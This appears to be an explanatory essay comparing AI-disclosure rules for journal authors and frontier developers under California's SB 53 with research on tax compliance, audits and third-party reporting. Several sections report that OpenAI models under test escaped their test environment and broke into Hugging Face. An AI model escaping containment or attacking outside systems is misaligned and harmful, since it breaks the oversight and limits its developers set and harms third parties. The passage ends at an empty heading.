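# Can mandatory self-disclosure of AI involvement be made reliable?

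## What is self-disclosure of AI involvement, and what would make it reliable?

Self-disclosure of AI involvement means that people and companies report their own use or development of AI, usually because a law or an institution requires it. The duty takes two main forms. The first is for people who publish text, images or other content to say when they made it with AI, as many scientific journals ask of their authors. The second is for companies that train the most capable AI models to tell the authorities when those models cause serious accidents, as laws passed in California, New York and Illinois require. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to putting the Californian law into practice, explains the reasoning behind the second duty: the companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the state trusts them to manage their risks and disclose the evidence, while public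 bodies get some power to check.

Both duties start with a self-declaration, a report by the party whose conduct is at issue. That party usually knows the facts best and often has the most to lose by disclosing them. Income tax has long relied on the same arrangement, so tax research is relevant here.

### An author and a developer

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, wants authors to state at submission whether they used AI tools such as chatbots. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, a medical researcher who has a chatbot draft part of a paper should describe how they used it in the cover letter and in the paper. The author makes this declaration to the journal, and readers see it if the paper is published. Failing to disclose AI use can amount to misconduct.

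Disclosing AI use can also make people think less of a researcher. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, describes an experiment in which Niszczota and Conway asked 402 American lay people to judge researchers who delegated part of their work. Participants found delegating to a language model less morally acceptable than delegating to a PhD student. They also trusted researchers who used a model less with future projects and expected their results to be less accurate. The experiment didn't specify whether the researcher had checked the model's output, and journal editors might judge differently. Still, authors have some reason to expect that disclosing AI use in a cover letter won't help them.

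Suppose a company loses control of a powerful model during internal use, and the model disrupts machinery at another firm and injures a worker. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, this is a "critical safety incident", which frontier developers must report. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and the law identifies them by computing power. The company has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The report covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally.

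A developer that reports an incident mostly risks drawing attention. SB 53 exempts these reports from public-records requests, but officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California's attorney general then opened an investigation, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, and members of Congress demanded records. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect that while reporting stays mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than companies that do not.

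### Completeness, accuracy and timeliness

A system of declarations is reliable to the extent that it is complete, accurate, and timely. Completeness is the share of required declarations that people make, accuracy is whether those declarations are correct, and timeliness is whether they arrive while the recipient can still act on them.

Tax researchers often combine the first two into a misreporting rate, the share of what was due that the declarant left out or misstated. If 100 items are due and people leave out 20 and misstate 10, the misreporting rate is 30 percent.

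Declarations of AI use can be common but inaccurate. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) analyzes the AI statements in papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The same statement appeared word for word in 95 submissions. It was thorough, but it is unlikely that 95 unrelated papers all involved exactly the same use of AI. A true statement can also leave out important information. Mirończuk points out that when an author writes that a model suggested citations, the reader still cannot tell whether the author understood and checked the result.

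The timeliness of a report depends on how long the developer takes to discover the incident and how long it then takes to report it. SB 53's 15-day deadline covers only the second delay, so a developer that takes three months to notice an incident and reports it the next morning has met the deadline.

Completeness is the hardest of the three to measure. It needs the true total, meaning the number of things that should have been declared, and the authority usually sees only the declarations that came in. Imagine three developers over one year:

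| Developer | Reportable incidents | Incidents reported | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| B | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| C | 10 | 9 | 90% |

An agency that receives the reports sees only the third column. A and B look equally safe and C looks the least safe, although C had half as many incidents as B and reported nearly all of them. The number of reports is the true total multiplied by the share reported, so the agency can't work out either factor from the reports alone. Tracking the reports over time doesn't help much. If C's reports drop from nine to three the following year, C may have had three incidents and reported them all, or it may have had ten again and chosen to report only three.

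This is roughly California's situation. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce an anonymized, aggregated yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, which will amount to the third column without the names. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that nobody in Sacramento or Washington can say how often models have gone rogue at companies that decided not to disclose it.

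He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched 75,172 journal papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed the use of AI writing tools. Because so few disclosures could simply mean that scientists rarely used these tools, they also estimated how much AI-written text the literature contained, using word-use statistics. For the first quarter of 2025, they put the ratio of apparent use to disclosure at about 40 to 1.

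The gap is so wide that it would remain even if the estimate were far off, but the figure of 40 is uncertain. The method works only on large groups of papers, not individual ones, and it may mistake formulaic technical prose or the English of non-native speakers for AI writing. It also cannot distinguish light polishing from wholesale drafting, so some of the undeclared papers may not have needed a declaration under their journal's rules.

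### What a declaration system consists of

The duty specifies who must declare what, to whom and by when. It also determines what silence means. Most people with taxable income must file a return every year, so a missing return is informative. When a journal asks every author a yes-or-no question, dishonest authors have to answer too, and a false "no" can later be used against them. In incident reporting, silence is ambiguous because a developer hiding an incident sends no report, just like a developer that had none.

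What must be disclosed is much less settled for AI than for tax. On authorship, Mirończuk describes a proposal by Resnik and Hosseini that would make disclosure mandatory only for intentional and substantial use, such as generating analysis or directly shaping the text. Disclosure would be optional for editing or brainstorming and unnecessary for phrase suggestions. ICMJE instead asks about any AI-assisted technology used to produce the work. The choice of definition changes the true total, and therefore the completeness score. A narrow enough definition can produce a perfect score while the authority learns almost nothing. A Cal OES official told the August hearing that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. If so, OpenAI's silence toward the state would not have lowered its completeness score.

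The rest of the system exists because the declarant might be wrong or lying. Third-party information is a record of the same fact that someone else sends to the authority. The standard example is the wage report an employer sends to the tax office. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes that how accurately individuals report income is closely related to whether such a report exists. Tax authorities can go further with withholding, where the payer deducts the tax before the taxpayer receives the money.

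The AI disclosure duties have little of this. A victim may notice an attack, as Hugging Face did, and members of the public can report incidents through California's online portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. A chatbot provider may have a record of a researcher's conversation, but the ICMJE rule requires disclosure only from the author.

In an audit, someone other than the declarant checks a declaration against the underlying records. The audit rate is the share of declarations audited in a given period. Penalties deter false or missing declarations, but only as far as someone is likely to discover the violation. With leniency, the authority encourages violators to come forward by lowering or dropping the penalty if they do so before being caught.

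### Why income tax is the best-studied comparison

Tax authorities can estimate total unreported tax by auditing a random sample of returns closely, a method that is simple in principle. Most audits target returns that look suspicious, which makes sense for collecting money but is useless for estimating the total, because those returns are unlike the rest. A random sample resembles the population it comes from, so if auditors find $2 million of unreported tax in a random 1,000 returns out of a million, the best estimate for the whole million is a thousand times as much, or $2 billion.

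The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has done this on a large scale. Its National Research Program, which began in 2001, sampled about 46,000 returns for its first study, according to Accounting Today's *National research program provides tax gap measure*. The IRS included extra high-income returns so that it could also draw conclusions about that group. Audits of this kind help estimate the "tax gap", the difference between what taxpayers owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) puts the gap for 2014 to 2016 at $496 billion a year, or 15 percent of the tax due.

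Even this true total is an estimate, and a less certain one than the headline figure suggests. The IRS applies a statistical correction for what its examiners miss, and GAO reports that this nearly doubles the estimate of income tax underreported by individuals, from $145 billion to $278 billion. The IRS has not analyzed why its examiners miss so much, and GAO adds that it does not know whether the correction is too large or too small.

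Still, a rough figure produced by a known method is far more than anyone has for AI incidents. Random audits need a list to sample from and records to check against, and tax authorities have both. A journal has a list of every paper it received, but often has no records beyond the finished text. AI developers may well have detailed logs, but nobody has a list of incidents, so auditors would have to sample something else, such as days of operation or test runs.

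### Why declarations go missing

Outsiders can't tell from a missing declaration why it is missing. The declarant may know that AI was involved and that the rule requires disclosure, but conceal it. They may not know that AI was involved, or they may know but misunderstand what the rule requires.

Tax figures suggest that concealment accounts for less unpaid tax than one might expect. *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026), from the British tax authority HMRC, attributes 35 percent of unpaid tax to a failure to take reasonable care, 16 percent to error and 12 percent to evasion. HMRC's breakdown for the previous year, *Tax gaps* (2025), attributes 12 percent to differences over how to interpret the law. HMRC calls these shares illustrative because they rest partly on assumptions and expert judgement. Carelessness is also a broad enough category to include some people who preferred not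 to check what they owed.

Nobody has a comparable breakdown for authors. He and Bu suggest that the disclosure rate is low because authors may not know the policy, may be unsure how much use triggers it, or may fear what editors and reviewers will think. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) put the last of these likely reasons in its headline, but He and Bu counted disclosures and did not measure motives. One reader who commented on the article had used voice-recognition software for years because of a disability, and could not see how a rule about "AI" would avoid lumping it in with ChatGPT. That person might not know what to declare, despite having nothing to hide. ICMJE is also concerned about concealment, and warns editors in *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* that authors may not disclose AI use even when asked.

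The Hugging Face break-in shows the other two causes affecting a developer. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. During those days, OpenAI could not have declared its part in the attack, however honest it was. Even once OpenAI knew the facts, the rule was hard to apply. Arnold and Llerena went through the legal definition element by element and concluded that it was unclear whether the law covered the event.

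Each cause needs a different remedy. Audits, third-party information and penalties can reduce deliberate concealment, because they change what people can expect to get away with. They do little for an author who has misread the policy and needs a clearer definition, worked examples and a form with specific questions. A developer that does not know what its models have done needs monitoring and logs. A heavier fine for failing to report known incidents may make matters worse, since the easiest way to avoid the fine is to know about fewer incidents. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in rules that base reporting duties on a company's own risk assessments. Unless the law also sets a minimum standard for those assessments, a company can reduce its duty to report by assessing risks less carefully or not at all.

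## Why is tax reporting accurate for wages and poor for business income?

Economists' standard model of deliberate concealment comes from Allingham and Sandmo, who in 1972 described a taxpayer choosing how much income to declare, knowing that the tax authority might find the rest and impose a penalty. They based the penalty on the undeclared income. In 1974 Yitzhaki based it on the evaded tax instead, which makes the arithmetic very simple.

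Someone who hides income to avoid $1,000 of tax pays nothing if the tax authority doesn't notice. If it does, which happens with probability p, they pay the $1,000 plus a penalty of s times that amount. On average they pay p(1+s) times $1,000, while an honest taxpayer pays $1,000. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average result, therefore does better by evading whenever p(1+s) is below 1.

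Suppose someone evades $1,000 in tax when the chance of detection is 0.4 percent and the penalty is 20 percent. The evader would pay $1,200 if caught, so the expected payment is $4.80 and the average gain is $995.20. With the same penalty, evasion would stop being profitable only once the chance of detection reached 83 percent (1 divided by 1.2). With the same chance of detection, the penalty would have to be 249 times the evaded tax.

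Real enforcement is much weaker than that. Around 2007, Denmark's tax agency audited 4.2 percent of individual returns (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010, *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*). It rarely imposed fines, because examiners found it hard to tell fraud from honest mistakes. An audit can also miss the hidden income, so p is usually lower than the audit rate. Most people are somewhat more cautious about risk than the model assumes, but a bet this favorable should still tempt many of them. The model seems to predict mass evasion, yet Americans pay about 85 percent of their taxes voluntarily and on time.

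Kleven and colleagues proposed that most taxpayers comply because they never get a good opportunity to cheat. Many other researchers concluded that taxpayers are more honest than the model assumes, because of guilt, patriotism or social norms.

### What an employer's report changes

A detection rate of 0.4 percent might be realistic for someone whose own declaration is the only record of their income, but it is far too low for an employee. A computer compares the employer's wage report with the employee's return and flags any gap, so the probability of detection, p, is close to 1 for wages even if the authority audits almost nobody. At that probability, hiding $1,000 of tax costs the employee about $1,200.

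Many people have both wages and business income. For example, an employee might earn $50,000 in wages and $2,000 from weekend cash jobs, all taxed at 30 percent. Hiding the cash would save $600. If people who are caught owe the tax plus a 20 percent penalty, and the chance of detection is 2 percent, the expected payment is only $14.40. Hiding $1,000 of the wages would save $300 but cost about $360, because the tax office would almost certainly notice. A purely selfish employee would therefore declare the wages and hide the cash. The tax return would cover 96 percent of the employee's income, even though the employee cheated as much as was worthwhile. An equally selfish plumber who earned the same $52,000 entirely in cash from households might declare very little.

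Kleven and colleagues let the chance of detection in their model depend on how much income a person hides. A taxpayer then hides income up to the point where p(1+s)(1+ε) = 1. Here p is the chance of detection, s is the penalty as a share of the evaded tax, and ε is the percentage by which p rises when hidden income grows by 1 percent. The formula includes ε because hiding more income also raises the chance that income already hidden will be detected.

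Someone who hides $1,000 of tax at a 2 percent chance of detection, and would owe the tax plus the 20 percent penalty if caught, can expect to pay $24 on average. If hiding another $10 raises the chance of detection to 3 percent, the expected payment rises to $36.36, so the taxpayer would pay $12.36 more on average to save $10. It makes sense to stop at $1,000, even though the chance of getting caught is still tiny. This happens only if the chance of detection rises very steeply, as it does when a return starts to contradict a third party's record.

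The extended model predicts that evasion will be rare overall in a country where third parties report most income, but common for the income they do not report. More audits or threats should change what people declare about this income, but have little effect on what they declare about income that third parties report.

### The American misreporting rates

The US figures fit this pattern. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) groups income by how much information the agency receives from others and whether the payer withholds tax:

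| What the IRS gets from the payer | Examples | Share misreported | Projected tax lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial reporting, plus withholding | Wages and salaries | 1% | $9 billion |
| Substantial reporting, no withholding | Interest, dividends, pensions | 6% | $22 billion |
| Little or no reporting | Sole proprietors' profits, rents, farm income | 55% | $179 billion |

Sole proprietors run unincorporated businesses by themselves. The IRS projects that their underreported nonfarm profits cost the government $117 billion in income tax for 2022, or 17 percent of the entire tax gap. Another $71 billion of the gap comes from income that third parties report only in part, such as capital gains and partnership profits.

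To calculate the share of income misreported, the IRS subtracts overstated income from understated income and divides the result by what people should have reported. It counts losses as positive amounts in the divisor, so if one shop should report a profit of $100,000 and another a loss of $80,000, it divides by $180,000. An $18,000 error then gives a misreporting rate of 10 percent, which is a fairer description than the 90 percent it would get by dividing by the net profit of $20,000.

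The rates come from the National Research Program and include the IRS's uncertain correction for income that examiners missed. But even if the last group's true rate were half as high, it would still be more than 25 times the rate for wages.

The audits are also old, covering returns for 2014 to 2016, and the random audits for 2016 included only returns that claimed certain tax credits, according to the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024). To project individual underreporting for 2022, the IRS assumed that taxpayers reported each line of the return as accurately as they had in the earlier period. It gives no margins of error and warns that its sample of people with very high incomes is small enough to miss a few very large evaders.

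The IRS projections assumed that reporting behavior stayed the same, so they could hardly have shown that it changed. This makes it hard to accept the agency's conclusion, released with the projections, that the tax gap had grown because of the economy and changes in the sources of income, and not because taxpayers behaved differently (IRS, 2024). Johnson, who was lead author on the 2024 projections, writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the agency has delayed the update it planned for fall 2025. In mid-November 2026 the 2022 figures were still the latest, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*.

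As in Britain, much of the missing tax probably has causes other than fraud. Running a business involves more bookkeeping than earning a salary, so business owners have more chances to make mistakes. GAO reports that the IRS doesn't have the data to separate willful from accidental misreporting. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates that fraud costs the government between $116 billion and $304 billion a year, or roughly 2 to 6 percent of the tax owed. That is well below the 15 percent tax gap, even though the estimate also covers some activity in the hidden economy.

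A wage report also helps prevent honest mistakes. An employee can copy the right number from it, and a careless employee knows that the IRS has the same number. The low misreporting rate for wages therefore reflects both deterrence and convenience, and the American figures can't show how much each contributes.

### The Danish experiment

Kleven and colleagues worked with Denmark's tax agency, SKAT, on a much more direct test. It covered about 42,800 taxpayers, of whom 25,020 were employees (including pensioners and the unemployed) and 17,764 were self-employed. The results below come from the 2010 working paper. *Econometrica* published the final article (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011).

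SKAT first divided the sample in half at random. It audited every item on the returns that one half filed in 2007, without warning these people before they filed. It did not audit the other half, even when its computers flagged a return as suspicious. The audits used 21 percent of the agency's audit resources for the year.

The examiners found evasion equal to 1.8 percent of income. Third parties had reported 95 percent of income to SKAT, and the evasion rate on that income was 0.3 percent. For the remaining 5 percent, which only the taxpayers had reported, the rate was 37 percent. This self-reported income accounted for 87 percent of the evasion detected.

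The 37 percent figure is inflated, for the reason the example of the two shops illustrates. It is a share of net self-reported income, which is small in Denmark because gains and deductions in that category almost cancel out. When Kleven and colleagues looked only at positive items, such as earnings, they found evasion of 15.8 percent for self-reported income and 0.2 percent for income that third parties had reported. These rates include only the evasion that examiners found, and examiners probably missed more of the self-reported income because it leaves fewer traces. The true rate for self-reported income is therefore higher than the measured one. The Danish 37 percent is also not directly comparable with the American 55 percent, which includes a correction for undetected income.

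In the Danish data, self-employed people were nearly as accurate as everyone else when SKAT had another source for their income. A third party reports some of that income, for example when a firm hires them as contractors and tells SKAT what it paid. Evasion was 0.9 percent on this part and 11.6 percent on the part they reported themselves. This is evidence against the explanation that people who start businesses are simply more inclined to evade tax.

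Most of the improvement in accuracy seems to come from third-party reporting itself, though the withholding that often accompanies it may well help. Among income that third parties reported, the evasion rate was 0.2 percent with withholding and 2.1 percent without it. The American drop from 6 percent to 1 percent is similar.

Kleven and colleagues also tested how well they could predict whose tax return an audit would change. Social and economic characteristics, including sex, age, marital status, church membership, home ownership and employer size, explained about 2 percent of the variation. A few facts about the return, mainly whether it contained self-reported income and how much, explained about 17 percent. The opportunity to misreport was clearly a better predictor than these personal characteristics. Women and church members were slightly less likely to have misreported, but church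 membership is a crude measure of honesty, so the results don't rule out a larger role for personal morals.

The temptation created by higher tax rates also mattered less. Denmark's marginal tax rate jumped from 49 to 62 percent at a certain income, and many self-employed people reported incomes near that threshold. If they had got there by hiding income, the audits should have moved them away from it. Much of the cluster remained after the audits, which suggests that people had mostly used legal ways to stay below the higher rate, although some may have hidden income that examiners did not find.

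An important limitation of the experiment is that SKAT randomized the audits but not which income third parties reported. Wages and cash earnings differ in other ways, some of which could affect evasion. The comparison within self-employment income reduces this concern but does not eliminate it.

In the simplest model, people who care only about money hide all of their self-reported income if p is very low. The examiners found that people had hidden roughly a sixth to a third of it, depending on how one counts. Undetected evasion probably explains part of the difference, and some self-reported items are riskier to hide than others. Still, some people evidently declared income that they could have hidden. With AI disclosure, an author's statement is often the only record, and the tax evidence suggests that a large minority will leave things out under those conditions, though it gives no reason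 to expect that everyone will lie.

### What audits and letters did the following year

The experiment's later stages tested whether people report more when they think detection is more likely. Between the returns filed in 2007 and those filed in 2008, reported net income grew by an average of 2,554 kroner (about $500) more in the audited half than in the unaudited half. That is 45 percent of the average amount the audits had added to reported income. Self-reported income made up 91 percent of the increase. Kleven and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on income that third parties reported, as one would expect if people already knew they couldn't hide it.

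SKAT contacted audited taxpayers only when an examiner saw something to correct. Most people who knew they had been audited had therefore also had their returns corrected, which may have made the agency look more effective than it was.

In 2008 SKAT also randomly selected some of the employees for a test of audit letters. About a month before the filing deadline, it wrote to a third of them that it would certainly audit their next return, and to another third that it would audit half of the people in their group. The rest got no letter. Danish taxpayers receive a return that SKAT has filled in with third-party data, and they can change it before the deadline. The changes people made after receiving a letter therefore mostly concerned things that SKAT could not have known from others.

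Of the people who got no letter, 13.4 percent changed the net income on their return. A letter raised that share by 1.65 percentage points, or about an eighth, and nearly all of the additional changes increased the tax bill. Letters that said an audit was certain had roughly twice the effect of letters that gave a 50 percent chance of one. Letters also had more effect on people SKAT had not audited the year before, probably because the people it had audited were already more careful.

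Letters telling people they would certainly be audited raised the number who corrected their returns by an eighth, which is a fairly modest response. Kleven and colleagues point out that even a guaranteed audit is far from certain to detect evasion, because an examiner without records may never find a cash payment. The letters also went only to people without self-employment income, who had less to hide. The researchers measured how many people changed their returns, which is a poor guide to how much money was involved.

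Some recipients of the letters complained to SKAT about being singled out. Kleven and colleagues suspect that these were honest taxpayers, since a cheat would probably avoid drawing the agency's attention. Among people SKAT had not audited before, the letters may even have led a few more to lower their declared income, perhaps because they checked their returns and found mistakes in the agency's favor.

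### When the third party can be trusted

Third-party reporting doesn't work if the third party lies too. A restaurant owner could pay a cook $40,000, report $25,000, and share the saved tax with the cook. Kleven and colleagues, summarizing a 2009 paper by Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, write that this kind of collusion breaks down in large firms that keep verifiable business records, even when audits are rare and penalties are low. It can survive in very small firms and in businesses that operate off the books.

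Wages are probably reported more accurately partly because misreporting them at a large company would require many people to keep a secret. A large company needs accurate records to run its payroll, and many employees can see them. Suppose each employee has a 1 percent chance of exposing the scheme in a given year, out of anger or by accident. A firm with five employees would then have a 95 percent chance of going undiscovered that year, while a firm with 500 would have less than a 1 percent chance. The Danish audits fit this explanation, since people who worked in firms with fewer than ten employees were more likely to have misreported.

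For AI disclosure, this means that an outside record is worth more when many people keep it and they have no stake in what the declarant says. A chatbot company has little reason to falsify its logs for one author among millions of users. A small contractor that earns most of its revenue from testing one developer's models is in a position more like the cook's.

Businesses can also act as third-party reporters for each other. When one firm buys from another, the seller would like to hide the revenue, but the buyer wants to report the purchase so it can deduct the cost. Ecuador uses this conflict by requiring firms that want to deduct their purchases to list how much they bought from each supplier, along with the supplier's tax number. The tax authority can then add up the purchases that a firm's customers reported and compare the total with the revenue the firm declared.

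This works less well for a hairdresser or a corner shop. Their customers are mostly private individuals, who have nothing to deduct and so no reason to report what they paid. Ecuador's tax authority also receives data on credit card sales, which covers some of these purchases but not those made in cash.

### How Ecuadorian firms responded

Ecuador had been collecting digital purchase lists since 2007, but until 2011 it used them only in special cases, such as audits of large companies. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) found that in this period 24 percent of company tax returns declared less revenue than third parties had reported. Few firms declared exactly the amount that the tax authority could have calculated from its data, and they had little reason to, because it rarely checked.

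In 2011 and 2012 the tax authority emailed almost 8,000 firms to say that it had found more revenue than they had declared, and asked them to file a corrected return within ten business days. The discrepancy was over $50,000 in more than half of the cases, and 28 percent of the firms had originally declared no revenue.

Only 10 to 20 percent of the firms filed a correction. Some emails never reached the right person, but most firms simply didn't comply, and legal constraints made it hard for the authority to prosecute them. In the deterrence model, detection works because firms that are caught have to pay. In Ecuador, the authority had already detected the missing revenue, but the firms could still reasonably expect to pay nothing.

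The firms that did respond seem to have paid close attention to how much the authority knew. Some of the emails included the authority's calculation of the firm's revenue, and 36 percent of the firms that received this figure and amended their returns declared exactly that amount. On average, firms that knew the figure and corrected their revenue added 93 cents per dollar of the discrepancy. Firms that made corrections without knowing the figure added only 36 cents, so many of them were probably still underreporting.

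The authority nonetheless collected little additional tax, because companies pay tax on profit and the firms also declared higher costs, adding 96 cents for every additional dollar of revenue. A firm that corrected its revenue upward by $60,000 would typically have claimed another $57,600 in costs, leaving $2,400 more profit to tax. The item that firms increased most often was "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard to verify.

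Some of these costs may have been real. Carrillo and colleagues explain that Ecuador's tax authority chose firms to audit partly by looking for low profit as a share of revenue. A firm that wanted to declare little profit was therefore safer if it also declared little revenue, which could mean leaving out some of its genuine costs. Once the authority forced it to admit the revenue, it could claim those costs. But the researchers doubt that the firms were merely correcting sloppy returns. If they had been, firms with higher original profit rates should also have had higher profit rates on the corrected amounts, and the researchers found no such relationship. Without expensive audits, the authority couldn't tell real costs from invented ones, and either way it collected almost no additional tax.

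The same thing could happen with declarations of AI use. Suppose a journal could confirm with a chatbot provider that an author had used its product on a paper. The author would have to admit to using it, but could still describe the use as light editing when the chatbot had drafted whole sections. The journal would get more declarations, but they would be reliable only about whether the chatbot had been used.

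In Denmark, third parties reported nearly all income, so taxpayers could shift their evasion to few other items. In Ecuador, third-party records covered revenue much better than costs. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that third-party reporting alone is unlikely to raise much revenue in low-income economies, though it could become useful as it covers more transactions and authorities get better at checking the items it leaves out.

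## What do audits, penalties and appeals to honesty add?

When nobody else keeps a record of some income, such as a plumber's cash payments, a tax authority can examine the taxpayer's own records, threaten a penalty, or appeal to the taxpayer's honesty. Likewise, nobody else has a record of most authors' AI use, or of a model's misbehavior that affects no one outside the company developing it. AI disclosure therefore depends heavily on how well these three tools work.

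### How many returns the IRS audits

The *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025* puts the audit rate for individual returns at 0.3 percent for tax year 2021. That is the latest year for which the normal three-year limit on starting audits has passed, so the rate is unlikely to change much. Rates for later years are lower so far but will rise as the agency opens more audits.

| Income on the return, before losses | Audit rate, 2015 | Audit rate, 2021 |
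|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 1.8% |
| $1 to $25,000 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| $50,000 to $75,000 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| $200,000 to $500,000 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| $1 million to $5 million | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| $10 million or more | 9.5% | 6.6% |
| All individual returns | 0.6% | 0.3% |

People with low incomes face more audits than the middle class largely because the IRS checks many claims for the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. Those claims account for nearly half of the completed audits for 2021. The rate for self-employed people was higher than average in the mid-2010s, at roughly 1.5 percent a year, according to Beer, Kasper and colleagues (2017), in *Do Audits Deter Future Noncompliance?*

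The word "audit" also covers some fairly light checks. In fiscal year 2025 the IRS conducted 81 percent of its audits by mail, usually by asking for documents about a few items. In the 1990s it conducted more than 80 percent in person, according to *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025), which cites an average cost of $6,418 for a face-to-face audit and $564 for one by mail. About 40 percent of the people who receive a mail audit never respond, so a higher tax bill doesn't always mean that an examiner has established what the person earned.

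Audits have become even rarer since the staff cuts of 2025. The IRS had 27,217 people working on audits and collection in fall 2024 and 17,517 in January 2026, according to a report by the Treasury's inspector general summarized in Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026). The division responsible for small businesses and the self-employed, the taxpayers about whom the IRS learns least from third parties, opened no new audits from March 2025 until the fiscal year ended in September.

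### Random and targeted selection

Britain audits its riskier taxpayers more often. About a third of British income taxpayers must file a return, mostly because they have income that is hard to tax at source. *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2019) reports that between 1999 and 2009 these filers had a 2.8 percent chance of a targeted audit each year and a 0.04 percent chance of a random one. HMRC, the tax authority, targeted cases where something in the return or in other intelligence looked suspicious.

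In the random audits, examiners found that 36 percent of taxpayers had underpaid, by an average of £2,314. Averaged over all the audits, this came to £826 each. But 4 percent of the underpayers owed more than £10,000, and together they accounted for over 42 percent of the missing tax. They made up only about 14 in every 1,000 people audited, so an authority that can guess who they are will collect far more per audit than one that picks names at random.

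Random audits are still needed to estimate the true total. They also give HMRC data for improving its targeting, because examiners who look only where they expect trouble will rarely discover that they should be looking elsewhere.

An auditor can get some of both benefits by sampling risky groups more heavily and correcting for this afterward. Suppose a journal receives 9,000 ordinary papers and 1,000 from a field where AI use is common. It checks 100 at random from each group and finds 10 undeclared uses in the first and 40 in the second. Pooling the results would give a rate of 25 percent, or 2,500 papers. Scaling up each group separately gives a better estimate of 900 plus 400, or 1,300. The IRS corrects for the extra high-income returns in its National Research Program in the same way.

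### What examiners miss

Even a perfectly chosen sample measures only what examiners can find. The IRS corrects for this by comparing examiners with one another. McDermott (2023) gives a simple example in *The Federal Tax Gap*. If some examiners find that people underreport a type of income by 5 percent and others find 10 percent, the IRS assumes that the true figure is 10 percent and that the first group missed half. The actual calculation also allows for differences between the returns.

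These estimates can be too high because they don't account for findings that supervisors or appeals later overturn, and the correction can magnify that error. They can also be too low because comparing examiners can't reveal income that even the best of them miss.

Guyton and colleagues, whose 2021 study McDermott summarizes, found evidence of this problem among the rich. They looked at people whom the IRS had audited at random and who soon afterward disclosed foreign bank accounts, following an unrelated policy change. The auditors had not identified the offshore wealth in 93 percent of these cases. Some people might have opened accounts after their audits, but normal turnover could not explain so many. The researchers also found that ordinary targeted audits of some of the top 0.01 percent of earners had uncovered more evasion than the official method implied for that entire group.

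In the researchers' model, the lower half of taxpayers fail to report about 7 percent of their income, while most of the top 1 percent fail to report 20 to 25 percent. These figures depend on assumptions about unobserved evasion. The 93 percent figure is harder to dismiss because the taxpayers themselves later disclosed the accounts.

Random audits of AI developers would probably have a similar weakness. They could give a good estimate of the incidents that leave clear traces in logs but miss those in systems the auditor didn't know about. A low count would be reassuring only about the incidents that leave such traces.

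### What people report after an audit

In the Danish experiment, audited taxpayers reported more income the following year. Advani and colleagues had enough data to see how long such an effect lasts. They compared people who filed the more than 53,000 returns that HMRC selected at random with people whose returns it could have selected but did not.

About a third of the selected cases never received an audit, mainly because local offices were too busy, and about 2 percent of the comparison group received a targeted one. Selection therefore raised the chance of an audit by about 66 percentage points. To estimate the effect of an audit itself, the researchers essentially divided the difference between the groups by 0.66. This avoids comparing audited people with those the offices chose to skip, who might have been more honest.

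An audit raised the tax people reported for at least five years afterwards. The additional tax totalled £1,230 over that period, 1.5 times what the audit itself had recovered. The effect peaked in the second year because many people had filed their next return before they heard about the audit. It had nearly disappeared by the eighth year.

Advani and colleagues considered three explanations for the improvement. If an audit teaches people that penalties are harsher than they thought, the effect should be permanent. If it makes them expect another audit soon, the effect should fade at about the same speed for every kind of income. If people become more careful because the authority now knows what they earn, only those caught misreporting should respond, and the effect should last longest for stable income, where last year's figure is a good guide to this year's.

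The evidence favors the third explanation. Six years later, the effect on pension income was still 80 percent of its peak. For dividends and self-employment income, which vary much more, it was close to zero after three years. The researchers also looked at people with two kinds of income, and in eight out of ten pairings the effect faded faster for the less stable one. They calculate a 5.5 percent probability of getting at least eight by chance. That calculation treats the pairings as independent, but they involve only five kinds of income. If all ten follow from a single random ranking of the five, the probability is about 12 percent.

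More convincingly, only people who had made errors on their returns changed what they reported, whether or not they received a penalty.

This is rather discouraging for income that nobody else reports, because that income tends to be volatile. Papers are similar, since a journal that examines how an author wrote one paper learns very little about how they wrote the next. Auditing a developer might have a more lasting effect, because the auditor would learn which systems it runs and what logs they produce, and those probably change more slowly.

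### When an audit finds nothing

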